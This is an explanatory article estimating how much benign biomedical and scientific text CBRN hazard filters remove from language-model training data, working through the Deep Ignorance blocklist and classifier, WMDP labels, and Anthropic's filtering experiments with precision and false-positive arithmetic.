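# How much benign biomedical and scientific text is lost when AI training data is filtered for weapons content

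## What a hazard filter does and what counts as benign text

A large language model learns to predict text from a large collection of existing text, called its training corpus. Developers gather most of that corpus from the web and scientific archives, and some of it could help a person build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Some developers therefore use a hazard filter, a rule or program that removes weapons-related text before training starts. No published filter is exact, and each also discards benign text, such as virology papers, medical abstracts, public-health pages and occasionally sports reports. This loss is called collateral removal, and its size depends considerably on how "benign" is defined.

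During the pretraining stage, developers train a model on hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjust its parameters slightly after each batch so that it predicts the next token better. Pretraining often ends with annealing, a shorter stage that uses a smaller corpus with a higher share of high-quality and specialist text. Hazard filters usually act on whole documents. A document is whatever the corpus stores as one item, such as a web page, an abstract, or a question with its answers.

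The most fully documented case is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project of the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. The project tested whether a model that never learned certain biology would stay ignorant of it when someone tried to retrain the model, which matters for models whose weights anyone can download and alter. The pretraining corpus held about 500 billion tokens of web text in 409,935,485 documents, or roughly 1,200 tokens per document. The annealing corpus held 50 billion tokens, half from web pages and the rest from academic papers, Wikipedia, question-and-answer pages and instruction exercises.

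The share of text lost depends on whether one counts documents or tokens. In that annealing corpus, academic papers made up 35% of the documents but only 23% of the tokens, because most entries were about as long as an abstract.

### The stand-in for dangerous knowledge

A filter needs examples of what it should catch, but a public collection of real weapons instructions would help attackers, so researchers use a harmless stand-in. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy; Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) sorts biology into three levels. Green is general knowledge, such as what mitochondria do. Yellow is expert virology and techniques such as reverse genetics, the reconstruction of viruses from genetic material. Red is direct weapons information. The multiple-choice test covers only yellow knowledge, on the reasoning that a model without it will also lack much of the red knowledge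 that builds on it.

The biology part of the test, WMDP-Bio, has 1,520 questions according to the paper. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, the blog post that accompanies the O'Brien paper, gives the number as about 1,200. The questions fall under six headings, including dual-use virology, historical bioweapons and viral vector research.

Two collections of papers from PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, accompany the test. The "forget" collection has 24,453 papers, including those the question writers used. The "retain" collection has 66,360 papers on general biology. Li and colleagues excluded every forget paper from it and used keywords to remove other papers on the test's topics. The forget collection has about sixteen papers for every test question, so it seems to cover whole research topics more than a set of risky facts.

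A stand-in also lets researchers publish. EleutherAI points out that the knowledge is not unsafe in itself, so its team could be fairly open about data and results, though O'Brien and colleagues still withheld the documents their filters removed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) goes further and uses all of medicine as the knowledge to remove. However, every loss is then measured relative to the stand-in. When medicine is the target, removing it counts as success, so the result does not show how much medicine a weapons filter would remove.

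### One abstract through the filter

One of the removed documents that O'Brien and colleagues print is an abstract about hepatitis B. The researchers compared microRNAs, short molecules that regulate genes, in blood cells from healthy donors and from patients with chronic infection or liver failure. They found raised levels of 45 microRNAs and lowered levels of 62, and suggested that the pattern might help explain the liver disease. The abstract does not discuss growing, altering or spreading a virus.

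The filter first checked the abstract against a blocklist of 6,178 terms. A document with fewer than two matches stays in the corpus without further review. O'Brien and colleagues print a random sample of 100 blocklist terms, including "bioinformatics", which the abstract uses twice.

A classifier then scored it from 0 to 1. The classifier was a small language model that the team had trained to tell the forget papers, and text like them, from everything else. A higher score means a closer resemblance to the forget papers.

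In the last step, the filter compared each document's score with a threshold and removed the documents that scored above it. The team set the threshold at 0.0105, choosing to err towards removing too much. O'Brien and colleagues do not give this abstract's score, but it must have been above 0.0105 because the filter removed the abstract. If one reads the scores as probabilities, the filter would have removed the abstract even if the classifier had given it a 98% chance of being harmless.

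Lowering a filter's threshold removes more of the targeted text but also more benign text. A threshold is meaningful mainly for its own classifier. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) chose 0.939 in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, but they used a different classifier with different training examples, so readers can't tell from the two thresholds alone which filter is stricter.

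If developers replace the documents they filter out, the model trains on as much text as before but loses coverage of some subjects. O'Brien and colleagues filled the gaps in their annealing corpus with documents that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had then cleared. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered corpus from a larger pool so that it had as many examples as the unfiltered one.

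### Precision, recall and the false positive rate

A filter can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. It can remove a target document (a true positive, TP) or keep a benign one (a true negative, TN). It can also remove a benign document (a false positive, FP) or keep a target one (a false negative, FN). Three ratios follow:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad \text{false positive rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

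Precision is the share of removed items that are target items. Recall is the share of target items that the filter removes. The false positive rate is the share of non-target items that the filter removes.

O'Brien and colleagues tested their blocklist, without the classifier, on about 30,300 labelled documents and reported a precision of 44% and a recall of 98%. The test set held 10,809 target documents and 19,521 others, and with those two totals the precision and recall are enough to reconstruct the counts, here to the nearest hundred:

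| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target documents | 10,600 | 200 | 10,800 |
| Other documents | 13,500 | 6,000 | 19,500 |

The false positive rate is 13,500 / 19,500, or 69%. About a third of the "other" documents were web pages included in the test set because the blocklist had flagged them, so they were certain to count as false positives. Without those pages, the rate is about 53%.

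Nor does precision carry over from a test set to a real corpus, because it depends on how common the target is. If a share $\pi$ of the corpus belongs to the target, and the filter has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a filter has a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 5%. Its precision is 92% on a test set like the one above, where 36% of the documents are targets, but only about 17% on a corpus where 1% are targets. From a million documents in that corpus, it would remove 9,800 target documents and 49,500 others.

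How serious it is to lose 49,500 documents, 5% of all the benign text, depends on which fields they come from. If all of them came from a field with 100,000 documents in the corpus, that field would lose about half its text, and the overall false positive rate would still be 5%.

### Three kinds of benign loss

"Benign" covers documents that different people would miss for different reasons.

Some of the removed text is unrelated to the filter's target, such as the Wikipedia page on the 2020 Conference USA men's basketball tournament, which organisers called off after a day because of COVID-19. Removing such a page is clearly a mistake, but it does little harm to a model intended for biologists.

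Harmless biomedical text comes from a field near the filter's target but gives an attacker no meaningful help. The hepatitis B abstract is an example. A model trained without many such abstracts may know less about liver disease without being any safer.

Dual-use text helps legitimate work but could also help an attacker. Text about viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into cells, is an example. WMDP-Bio has 345 questions on them, including one on which vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. Anyone training in gene therapy needs to know that. Li and colleagues acknowledge the medical benefits of this research, but judge that wide public access to information about vectors has little value and could do harm. A gene therapist may well disagree, and measuring the filter won't settle a dispute over how much benefit justifies how much risk.

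The measured loss can depend mostly on which kinds of removed text are counted as benign. O'Brien and colleagues print twelve randomly sampled documents that their two-stage filter removed, two from each of six sources. On a plain reading, four are unrelated text: the basketball page, a news item on oil prices, a programmer's question about protecting compiled code, and some French translation exercises that mention drought monitoring. The other eight are biological or medical, and none gives an attacker obvious help. Counting only unrelated text gives a loss of four in twelve, while including harmless biomedical text raises it to twelve in twelve. The sample cannot be used to estimate the loss across the whole corpus, because it includes two documents from each source regardless of how much of the removed text came from that source. Counting dual-use text as well would not change the result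 for this sample, but it would for a batch of papers on viral vectors.

### Wrong by the labels, or wrong labels

A classifier makes an error against its own labels when it removes a document that its designers would have marked as non-target. The basketball page is an example. Better training examples or a better classifier should make such errors rarer. O'Brien and colleagues call this "a tractable engineering problem", and they are probably right about errors of this kind.

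When hazard labels are too broad, a filter removes benign text that its error counts don't include. Suppose the forget collection contains a gene-therapy paper on viral vectors. Removing the paper is correct according to the labels, so it counts as a true positive and raises the filter's precision. Improving the classifier's accuracy on these labels makes the loss worse, because the filter then removes such papers more reliably.

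Whether a document counts as benign can depend on the definition used. One of the twelve samples is a short Wikipedia page explaining why doctors combine antibiotics against resistant infections. O'Brien and colleagues place the pages on drugs and antimicrobial resistance that their filter removed from Wikipedia among the likely target documents, and reserve "false positives" mainly for non-technical pages about pandemics. By that account the antibiotics page was probably a correct removal, but by the definitions above it is harmless biomedical text and its removal is collateral. O'Brien and colleagues say they did not try to settle where the boundary should be and took WMDP-Bio as their target.

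Good test scores do not establish how a filter will treat real documents, particularly when the labels are artificial. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they had language models write some. Answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions served as harmless examples, and answers to WMDP questions as harmful ones. Their best classifier reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 as perfect) of 0.96. Yet when they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons-related questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. The filter they chose, a classifier that needs less compute and has an F1 of 0.94, did lower the model's score on those questions. When they read samples of the text it flagged, they found the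 kind of content they had meant to remove. The samples suggest that the filter removes little unrelated text, but they are weaker evidence about dual-use text, which would also fit the description of what the filter was meant to remove.

### What developers disclose

Several large developers report filtering their training data, mostly in a sentence or two. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists CBRN material among the content its classifiers remove, along with child sexual abuse material, hateful content and violence. It adds that filtering alone cannot deal with harms that depend on context, and that most of the effective safety work comes after pretraining. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models with downloadable weights, reports that the company reused the GPT-4o filters, with particular attention to "hazardous biosecurity knowledge".

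OpenAI's companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), reports that the company also downsampled several biology-related datasets by a factor of about two. Downsampling is less selective than a hazard filter because it removes documents without scoring them, whether they are benign or dangerous.

Other statements are vaguer. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions "considerable safety filtering" of pretraining data but does not name weapons among the harms it lists alongside. Meta says its protections for Muse Spark begin with filtering the model's training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes the text used for the company's 2026 flagship as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". Chen and colleagues' account of Anthropic's experiment gives more detail than any of these on method, threshold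 and effect on test scores, but it does not give the share of documents that the threshold removed.

In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that no frontier developer had given precise details of what it filtered, how, how much, or how well it worked. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for their study, says this is because companies guard their pretraining methods from competitors and worry about copyright claims. The missing percentages matter more as corpora grow. GPT-6 Astra's training text contains more than 10 trillion tokens, according to OpenAI's summary, so a filter that removed 1% of it would discard over 100 billion tokens, twice the entire annealing corpus in the O'Brien study.

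## Why filters flag ordinary biomedical text

A hazard filter relies on a document's vocabulary, or on its resemblance to documents already labelled, because it cannot measure danger directly. Ordinary biomedical text is often similar to hazardous text on both measures. O'Brien and colleagues describe their filter in enough detail to trace many of its mistakes to particular design choices.

### From 15,231 papers to 6,178 terms

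The blocklist started from 15,231 papers in the forget collection. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted specialist terms from each paper. Its prompt specified the names of organisms, compounds and diseases, methods and processes, and technical abbreviations, with a preference for terms that rarely appear outside scientific writing. These criteria select for scientific language in general, and most science is harmless. The prompt also ruled out words that COVID-19 had made common, such as "pandemic" and "coronavirus", but "coronaviruses" still appears in the published sample of 100 terms. The only medical words on the removed basketball page are "COVID-19 pandemic", so some variant of those probably reached the list as well.

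O'Brien and colleagues then had Llama judge each term on its own for relevance to biological risk, using criteria they withheld. A term had to match only one criterion to be kept. The test was evidently loose, because "memory b cells" (immune cells that respond to infections the body has encountered before) and "immunosuppressive therapies" both passed.

In the last step, the team compared how often each term appeared in target papers and in general biology papers, and kept a term only if target papers made up at least 40% of its occurrences. (O'Brien and colleagues give the 40% as the result of a formula in the appendix, but that formula divides a percentage by a count, which would not produce such a share.) A term could therefore pass with up to 60% of its occurrences in papers the filter was supposed to spare. The training set had 15,231 target papers and 59,041 other texts, so a term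 spread evenly across them would have 21% of its occurrences in target papers. To reach 40%, a term had to be about 2.6 times as common per document in target papers as in the rest.

Ordinary laboratory terms can easily meet the list's 40% cut-off. "Taq dna polymerase" is on the list, although this enzyme copies DNA in the polymerase chain reaction, a routine step in genetic testing, forensics and most of molecular biology. So are "t4 dna ligase", which joins pieces of DNA, "dulbecco's modified eagle medium", a liquid for growing cells, and "bioinformatics". Virologists use all of these terms more than the average biologist does, which is enough to put them on the list.

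Some of these terms probably come from methods sections, where researchers list their reagents. The sample includes a commercial kit for extracting DNA from blood. When O'Brien and colleagues later retrained their models on the WMDP biology forget collection, two passes over its 24,453 documents came to 305 million tokens, or about 6,200 tokens per document, the length of a full paper. However, *CRISP* (2025), a paper on removing knowledge from trained models, describes the entries in the WMDP biology collections as abstracts, which seldom name kits.

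### One hit, two hits or three

O'Brien and colleagues give three different thresholds for the number of blocklist terms that sends a document to the classifier. They first describe the threshold as "two or more" terms, but a few lines later they exempt documents that "do not contain more than two", which would put it at three. In their diagram, one term is enough. The example sentence, "Cover your cough to prevent spreading pathogens", goes to the classifier because of "pathogens" and then stays in the corpus. The discrepancy remains in the version published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

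The team probably used a threshold of two or more terms. The appendix comparing versions of the filter uses that rule, as does the blog post by O'Brien and colleagues. It is less clear whether a repeated term counts more than once. If it does, the word "bioinformatics" alone was enough to qualify the hepatitis B abstract for review.

The programmer's question about protecting compiled code is harder to explain. It contains no evident biology, yet under this rule it must have matched at least two terms. O'Brien and colleagues describe the first stage as "simple string lookups". If those lookups match parts of words, a short abbreviation on the list could match letters inside an unrelated word, though this is only a guess.

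### Longer documents collect more hits

The rule counts hits without regard to length, so a long document has more chances to reach two. Suppose stray hits occur at random in harmless text, at an average of 0.5 per 1,000 words. This rate is an assumption for illustration, because nobody has published a measured one. If $\lambda$ is the expected number of hits in a document, the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent rare events, gives the probability of at least two:

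$$P(\text{two or more})=1-e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda)$$

A 1,000-word text has $\lambda=0.5$ and a 9% chance of two hits. A 6,000-word paper has $\lambda=3$ and an 80% chance, although its vocabulary is no more suspicious. The three wordings of the rule would give quite different filters:

| Hits needed | 1,000-word text | 6,000-word paper |
|---|---|---|
| One or more | 39% | 95% |
| Two or more | 9% | 80% |
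| More than two | 1.4% | 58% |

In real documents, terms don't occur independently. A document that mentions one immune cell will probably mention others, so hits cluster in some documents. With strong clustering (a negative binomial distribution with a dispersion parameter of 0.5) and the same average rates, the chance of reaching two hits is 12% for the short text and 46% for the long one. This gap is narrower than under independence, but the longer document is still about four times as likely to reach the threshold.

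Because longer texts are more likely to be flagged, a filter can remove a larger share of the words than of the documents. In a collection with equal numbers of 1,000-word and 6,000-word texts, the original Poisson figures imply that the filter would remove 45% of the documents but 70% of the words. O'Brien and colleagues report removal rates by document, but the academic entries in their annealing corpus average only about 370 tokens, so the gap is probably modest there. The gap would be larger in a corpus of full papers, where the same blocklist would flag many articles whose abstracts it would pass.

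### What the classifier learned from

The classifier is meant to keep benign documents that the blocklist has flagged, but in the main experiments it was used only on the annealing corpus. In the much larger pretraining stage, both the "strong" and "weak" filters removed any document with two or more blocklist hits. Running the classifier on the flagged pretraining documents takes about 0.2% of the compute needed to train the model, so compute doesn't explain the choice. The team also trained models with the classifier at both stages, but the blocklist alone lowered scores on the target test slightly more.

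The classifier is a version of ModernBERT-Large that the team trained on 198,184 labelled documents:

| Training documents | Target | Non-target | Share labelled target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original papers and other reference texts | 15,231 | 59,041 | 21% |
| Rewrites as lectures, exams or articles | 45,801 | 18,575 | 71% |
| Web pages labelled by Llama | 6,485 | 53,051 | 11% |
| All | 67,517 | 130,667 | 34% |

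The most serious weakness is in the non-target papers, most of which come from the retain collection. Li and colleagues had used keywords to exclude papers on the topics of their biosecurity questions from that collection. They were studying unlearning, which means making a trained model forget one subject while it keeps others. A wide gap between the two collections is useful for unlearning but a poor basis for a filter. A benign paper on hepatitis B or influenza vaccines is likely to contain an excluded keyword, so the classifier would be trained on few such papers with a non-target label. *CRISP* describes the target set as expert-level virology and the retain set as general biology. A classifier can separate those two sets by recognising virology, without learning anything about which virology is dangerous.

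A small calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Take all the papers on some topic, such as a particular virus, and let $p$ be the true share of them that belong to the target. Suppose the training set includes every target paper, but the keyword exclusion lets through only a share $k$ of the benign ones. A classifier that fits this training set perfectly will learn a different share, $p'$:

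$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If 5% of the papers really belong to the target and the keywords let through 5% of the benign ones, then $p'$ is 51%. The classifier would rate a paper on this virus as more likely than not to be a target, even though 19 in 20 such papers are harmless. The real value of $k$ is unknown, partly because Li and colleagues did not publish their keyword list, as O'Brien and colleagues point out.

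The same bias affects the blocklist, since its 40% cut-off relied on the same general biology papers. The list includes "herpes simplex virus type 1" and "inactivated vaccine", which are everyday medical terms. In a comparison set with biosecurity topics removed, they would seem to occur almost only in the target set.

The web pages partly fix this. O'Brien and colleagues had Llama label about 75,000 pages that the blocklist had flagged. It marked 89% as non-target, so the classifier's training data did include many benign documents with suspicious vocabulary. But the pages came from a general web crawl, and a news story about a vaccine reads very differently from a paper on one. The prompt also told Llama to label borderline text as target and to be "inclined towards" that label for technical text related to COVID. A page on a vaccine trial or on hospital treatment for COVID could easily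 fall under that instruction, and a classifier trained on the labels would then remove similar pages.

The rewrites may have added their own bias. Nearly all the target examples were scientific papers, and the team worried that the classifier would miss the same knowledge in other forms. They therefore had a Llama model rewrite every target paper, but only some of the general biology papers, as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article. As a result, 71% of the rewritten documents were targets, compared with 21% of the originals. A classifier trained on this data could learn to flag biology because it is written like a lecture or an exam. O'Brien and colleagues don't report testing whether theirs did.

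All the training text was in English. The annealing corpus contains many translation exercises, including the removed French one on drought monitoring, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the filter may have misjudged some of them because the language was unfamiliar.

### A threshold near zero

These biases raise the scores of some harmless documents, and with a threshold of 0.0105, a small increase is enough to flag them. In the example above, a paper on the virus with a true one-in-a-thousand chance of belonging to the target would score about 0.02, nearly twice the threshold.

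O'Brien and colleagues deliberately set a low threshold of 0.0105, which removed 4.96% of the annealing documents. They also released a model trained on data filtered at a threshold of 0.5, which removed 2.02%. About three in five of the documents removed at the lower threshold must therefore have scored below 0.5, which means the classifier rated them more likely non-target than target.

O'Brien and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that the loss did little visible damage. In the blog post, they write that their results moved them towards the view that underfiltering is a more common concern than overfiltering. Their argument relies on benchmark scores, so it can be no stronger than the benchmarks' coverage of the lost fields. In the paper, they concede that the filters "likely have high false-positive rates" and expect that better ones could remove far less text.

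Length matters again at this stage. ModernBERT reads at most 8,192 tokens at a time, or about 6,000 English words, so the filter splits longer documents into chunks and removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless chunk with probability $f$, and errors in different chunks are independent, the probability of losing a harmless document with $n$ chunks is

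$$1-(1-f)^n$$

With an error rate of 5% per chunk, a document of two chunks has a 10% chance of removal, one of five chunks has a 23% chance, and a textbook of 100,000 tokens, which fills thirteen chunks, has a 49% chance. These are upper estimates, because chunks of the same document share a subject and style and tend to be misjudged together. If the errors coincided completely, the chance would stay at 5%, so the true figure for each document should lie between 5% and the estimate given here.

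If a medical textbook's chapter on infectious disease scores above the threshold, the filter removes the whole book, including the chapters on the heart and the kidneys. Other documents long enough to lose unrelated material this way would include theses, long reviews and clinical guidelines. Few documents in the annealing corpus are that long, since they average about 560 tokens.

### Anthropic's six classifiers

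The obvious way to flag less ordinary text is to use a better classifier. Chen and colleagues compared six ways of scoring documents for CBRN content. Two of them use a "constitution", a written set of rules describing the content to flag.

| Method | How it scores a document | What it runs on |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned constitutional classifier | Applies what it learned from labelled harmful and harmless text | A small language model |
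| Prompted constitutional classifier | Checks the text against the constitution | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Holdout loss, fine-tuned | Compares how well an ordinary model and one trained on harmful documents predict the text | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Holdout loss, prompted | Makes the same comparison, but the second model only sees harmful documents in its prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| FastText | Weighs individual words and word pairs | A simple classifier, orders of magnitude cheaper than the small model |
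| Named entities | Measures the density of listed CBRN names | Text matching, the cheapest option |

The holdout-loss methods assume that a model trained on harmful documents will find similar documents unusually easy to predict. The named-entity method is the most similar to O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist, but it measures density, so length alone doesn't make a paper more suspicious. However, a long document with one dangerous page can have a low density and stay in the corpus.

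The prompted classifier, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored best on the synthetic test documents but was too expensive to run over an entire pretraining corpus. Chen and colleagues instead scanned the corpus with the fine-tuned classifier, which had scored almost as well, and tried two additions. Flagging documents by named entities in parallel brought no consistent improvement, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the text that contained those names. Adding the prompted classifier as a second step backfired, slightly raising the model's score on the weapons-related questions.

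Besides the mismatch between real and synthetic documents, Chen and colleagues suggest that harm may be too nuanced to specify in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn to recognise it from labelled examples. Both explanations are conjectures, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

The make-up of the synthetic test somewhat supports the idea of a mismatch. Its harmless documents were based on questions from MMLU, a broad academic test, while its harmful ones were based on expert-level WMDP questions. A classifier that flagged every expert-level text on viruses could do very well on this test, since it contained few or no harmless texts of that kind. The retain papers left the same gap in O'Brien and colleagues' training data, so both projects had few examples of the benign specialist writing about pathogens that a biomedical user would most want the filter to keep.

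The failed second step also shows a limit of two-stage designs. If the second classifier has to confirm what the first one flagged, it can only return documents to the corpus, which helps when most of those documents are benign. Chen and colleagues' result suggests that their second classifier also returned too much of the target content. That can't explain why the resulting model scored above the unfiltered one, but the difference may be noise. O'Brien and colleagues had some protection against this problem because they trained their second-stage classifier partly on real web pages that the first stage had flagged. But the labels on those pages came from a prompted language model, the kind of classifier that had performed poorly in Anthropic's filter.

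## How much benign text is removed

O'Brien and colleagues appear to have published the only removal rates for a filter aimed at weapons-related biology. They give each rate as a share of documents.

| Corpus | Filter | Share removed | Documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (409.9 million documents) | Blocklist alone | 8.42% | 34.5 million |
| Pretraining | Blocklist, then classifier at 0.5 | 0.94% | 3.9 million |
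| Annealing (89.0 million documents) | Blocklist alone | 9.36% | 8.3 million |
| Annealing | Blocklist, then classifier at 0.0105 | 4.96% | 4.4 million |
| Annealing | Blocklist, then classifier at 0.5 | 2.02% | 1.8 million |

(The printed total for the annealing corpus is 100,000 documents higher than the sum of its sources, which is too small a difference to change the rounded counts.)

The 4.96% figure is the removal rate of what the team calls its "weak filter", not the total loss for the model trained with it. Because the blocklist worked alone during pretraining, filtering removed a total of about 38.9 million of that model's 499 million documents, or 7.8%. For the "strong filter" model, which used the blocklist alone at both stages, the total was 42.8 million, or 8.6%, so the two models' losses differ by only about 0.8 percentage points despite their names.

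O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model with the 0.0105 classifier at both stages, but they don't report what share of the pretraining corpus this filtering removed. The share must lie between 0.94% and 8.42%.

All these rates count target documents along with benign ones. Separating the two requires the filter's precision, which is much harder to pin down.

### The blocklist on labelled documents

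O'Brien and colleagues tested the blocklist on two sets of labelled documents. The first contained papers from the forget and retain collections, some documents on other subjects such as law and physics, and the rewrites of papers as lectures, exams and articles. On this set the blocklist had a precision of 58.28% and a recall of 98.02%. The second set added 7,664 web pages, which lowered precision to the 44.02% given earlier and left recall at about 98%.

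The first test is more informative. It had 9,782 target texts and 12,884 others. The blocklist's recall was 98.02%, so it flagged about 9,590 of the target texts. If those were 58.28% of everything it flagged, it flagged about 16,450 texts, including about 6,860 false positives. The false positive rate is then 6,860 / 12,884, or the 53% mentioned earlier. These counts imply an accuracy of 68.9%, close to the reported 68.75%. Leaving out the rewrites would give an accuracy of 82%, so the test must have included them.

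The blocklist flagged 53% of a set made up mostly of general biology. Li and colleagues had already used keywords to exclude biosecurity topics from the general biology papers, so the blocklist would probably flag a larger share of ordinary papers on viruses and vaccines.

But the rate does not apply to every collection of scientific text. The annealing corpus contains 31.1 million academic entries, and the blocklist flagged 8.3 million annealing documents across all sources. Even if all of those were academic, the blocklist would have flagged only 27% of the academic entries. Many academic entries come from fields far from biology, and most are short, so they have fewer chances to match two terms.

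The fall in precision on the second test is weak evidence of how the blocklist performs on the web, because the blocklist had already flagged all the added pages. Precision on those pages alone is 13%, so the team could have produced any figure between 13% and 58% by adding more or fewer of them.

Recall on the web is unknown for a similar reason. The added pages include 1,027 target pages, but the blocklist had selected all of them, so they can't show how many it missed. Measuring recall would require labeling pages that the blocklist had let through, which O'Brien and colleagues don't report doing.

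### About 30 million off-target web pages

The labelled web pages are more useful for estimating what share of the removed pretraining text was benign. The team used Llama 3.3 70B to classify 74,865 flagged pages from the same web collection as the pretraining corpus, counted across its training, validation and test sets. The model classified 8,538 (11.4%) as containing the targeted content.

If the sample is representative, about 3.9 million of the 34.5 million documents removed from the pretraining data met the filter's own standard for removal. The other 30.6 million or so, roughly eight in nine, were removed by mistake and made up about 7.5% of the documents in the corpus.

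O'Brien and colleagues do not make this calculation, which uses published counts. They write that they did not measure how well their filters classified the real pretraining and annealing documents, because labelling so much text is difficult.

It is also unclear how they chose the 75,000 pages. A random sample of this size would have a chance error of only about 0.2 percentage points either way, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the selection and the judge.

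The team tuned Llama's prompt on validation documents but does not report having a biologist check the labels on the web pages. Some error in those labels would still leave most removed pages off target. If Llama missed half of all target pages and never mislabelled a harmless one, the true on-target share would be 23%, and about 27 million removed pages would still be off target. If Llama instead caught every target page but mislabelled one in twenty of the others, the on-target share would be about 7%, and the off-target count would rise to 32 million.

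Mistakes of the second sort seem more likely, since Llama was prompted to label borderline text as target. Even a correctly labeled page may not be dangerous, because the target is WMDP-Bio knowledge, which includes plenty of harmless biomedical text and dual-use text. If both count as benign, 30 million is too low.

The 0.94% rate provides a partial check. When the team applied the classifier after the blocklist at a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed 3.9 million of the 34.6 million pretraining documents that the blocklist had flagged. That is 11.2%, close to the 11.4% that Llama had judged on target.

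The match is weak evidence that Llama's labels were accurate, because the classifier learned from them. If Llama mislabeled some type of page, the classifier probably repeated the error across the whole corpus. The match does support the sampling, since a classifier trained on an unrepresentative 75,000 pages would probably have flagged a noticeably different share of the full set.

No similar estimate is possible for academic papers. Llama labeled only web pages, and the classifier's classifications of papers are a poor guide because its training data included few benign papers on pathogens. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would have cleared 78% of the annealing documents that the blocklist flagged, compared with 89% in pretraining. The lower figure could mean that the annealing corpus contains more target text, which is plausible given how many papers are in it, or that the classifier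 is worse at clearing papers than web pages.

Labelling a modest sample of the removed text would resolve much of this uncertainty. If biologists read 1,000 randomly chosen removed pages and found that the filter was meant to catch 11% of them, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. They could do the same for papers. But outsiders can't easily do this because the team withheld the documents its filters removed.

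### Why a small error rate outweighs a rare target

It may seem odd that a blocklist with a precision of 58% in one test should have a precision of about 11% on the web. The explanation is mostly the rarity of the target. The effect is easier to see if one rewrites the earlier formula for precision in terms of odds, again with $r$ for recall, $f$ for the false positive rate and $\pi$ for the target's share of the corpus:

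$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}}=\frac{r}{f}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The last fraction is the odds that a random document is a target before any filtering. The filter multiplies those odds by $r/f$.

The counts above give rough values for the pretraining corpus. If the blocklist caught 98% of target pages on the web, as it did in the tests, the corpus held about 4.0 million of them, or 1% of its documents. The 30.6 million wrongly removed pages are 7.5% of the 406 million non-target pages. So $r/f$ is about 13, which means the odds that a flagged page is a target are about 13 times the odds for a random page. But the odds for a random page are only about 1 to 101, so the odds for a flagged page are still only about 1 to 8.

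The borrowed recall figure has little effect on the false positive rate. If the blocklist caught only half the target pages, the corpus would have held twice as many, and the rate would still be about 7.6%.

With the same recall and the same 1% of target pages, a lower false positive rate would have changed the outcome as follows:

| False positive rate | Target pages removed | Other pages removed | Precision |
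|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% (estimate for the blocklist) | 3.9 million | 30.6 million | 11% |
| 1% | 3.9 million | 4.1 million | 49% |
| 0.1% | 3.9 million | 0.4 million | 91% |

A filter that wrongly removed one harmless page in a hundred would discard slightly more benign text than target text. A rarer target, such as actual weapons instructions, would require a lower false positive rate to keep the same ratio. If one page in 10,000 belonged to the target, a filter that caught every target page and wrongly removed 0.1% of harmless pages would remove about ten harmless pages for each target page.

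People who search large archives for rare items run into the same problem. *DEMUN* (2026), a project to find music notation, ran a first-stage filter over about 4 million images. The filter flagged about 100,000, of which only about 1,500 contained music. Its false positive rate was 2.5%, but 98.5% of the images it flagged contained no music. This was a good result for the project because a slower second stage could sort through the flagged images. In the O'Brien team's main experiments, the blocklist had no second stage during pretraining, so every false positive removed a benign document.

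A filter's false positive rate also depends on the text it is applied to. The blocklist's rate was 53% on the reference texts and, by the estimate above, 7.5% on the web. The web rate is lower because most web pages have nothing to do with biology and seldom contain two of the blocklist's specialist terms.

Losses are hard to predict from a test score. Chen and colleagues report an F1 of 0.94 for their chosen classifier on synthetic documents. If this reflected 94% precision and 94% recall on a test set in which half the documents were harmful, the false positive rate would be 6%, and precision would be only 14% on a corpus with 1% target text. But the samples of flagged pretraining data they read suggest a much higher precision.

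At least two things could explain the discrepancy. They may have used a stricter threshold for filtering than for the F1 score, and their harmless test documents, all on chemistry or biology, are harder to tell from weapons content than the average web page is. It is also unclear how many samples they read, or whether those samples came from near the threshold, where mistakes are most common.

### Documents and tokens

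Models train on tokens, so the share of tokens removed is arguably a better measure of loss than the share of documents, and the two can differ greatly. *FLUX* (2026), a project on selecting web text for quality, reports both for each of its filters, which target poor text rather than weapons content. One rule removed pages with too few words, which came to 9.0 million documents but only 0.47 billion tokens. Another removed pages with too many words, which came to 5,969 documents and 1.77 billion tokens. The second rule removed nearly four times as many tokens as the first, but only about one document for every 1,500 the first removed.

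O'Brien and colleagues don't report removal rates by token. If the removed pretraining pages were of average length, about 1,220 tokens, the blocklist discarded about 42 billion tokens, nearly as much text as the whole annealing corpus. The real figure is probably higher, because longer pages have more chances to match two terms. If the removed pages were twice the average length, the loss would be 84 billion tokens, or 17% of the pretraining corpus.

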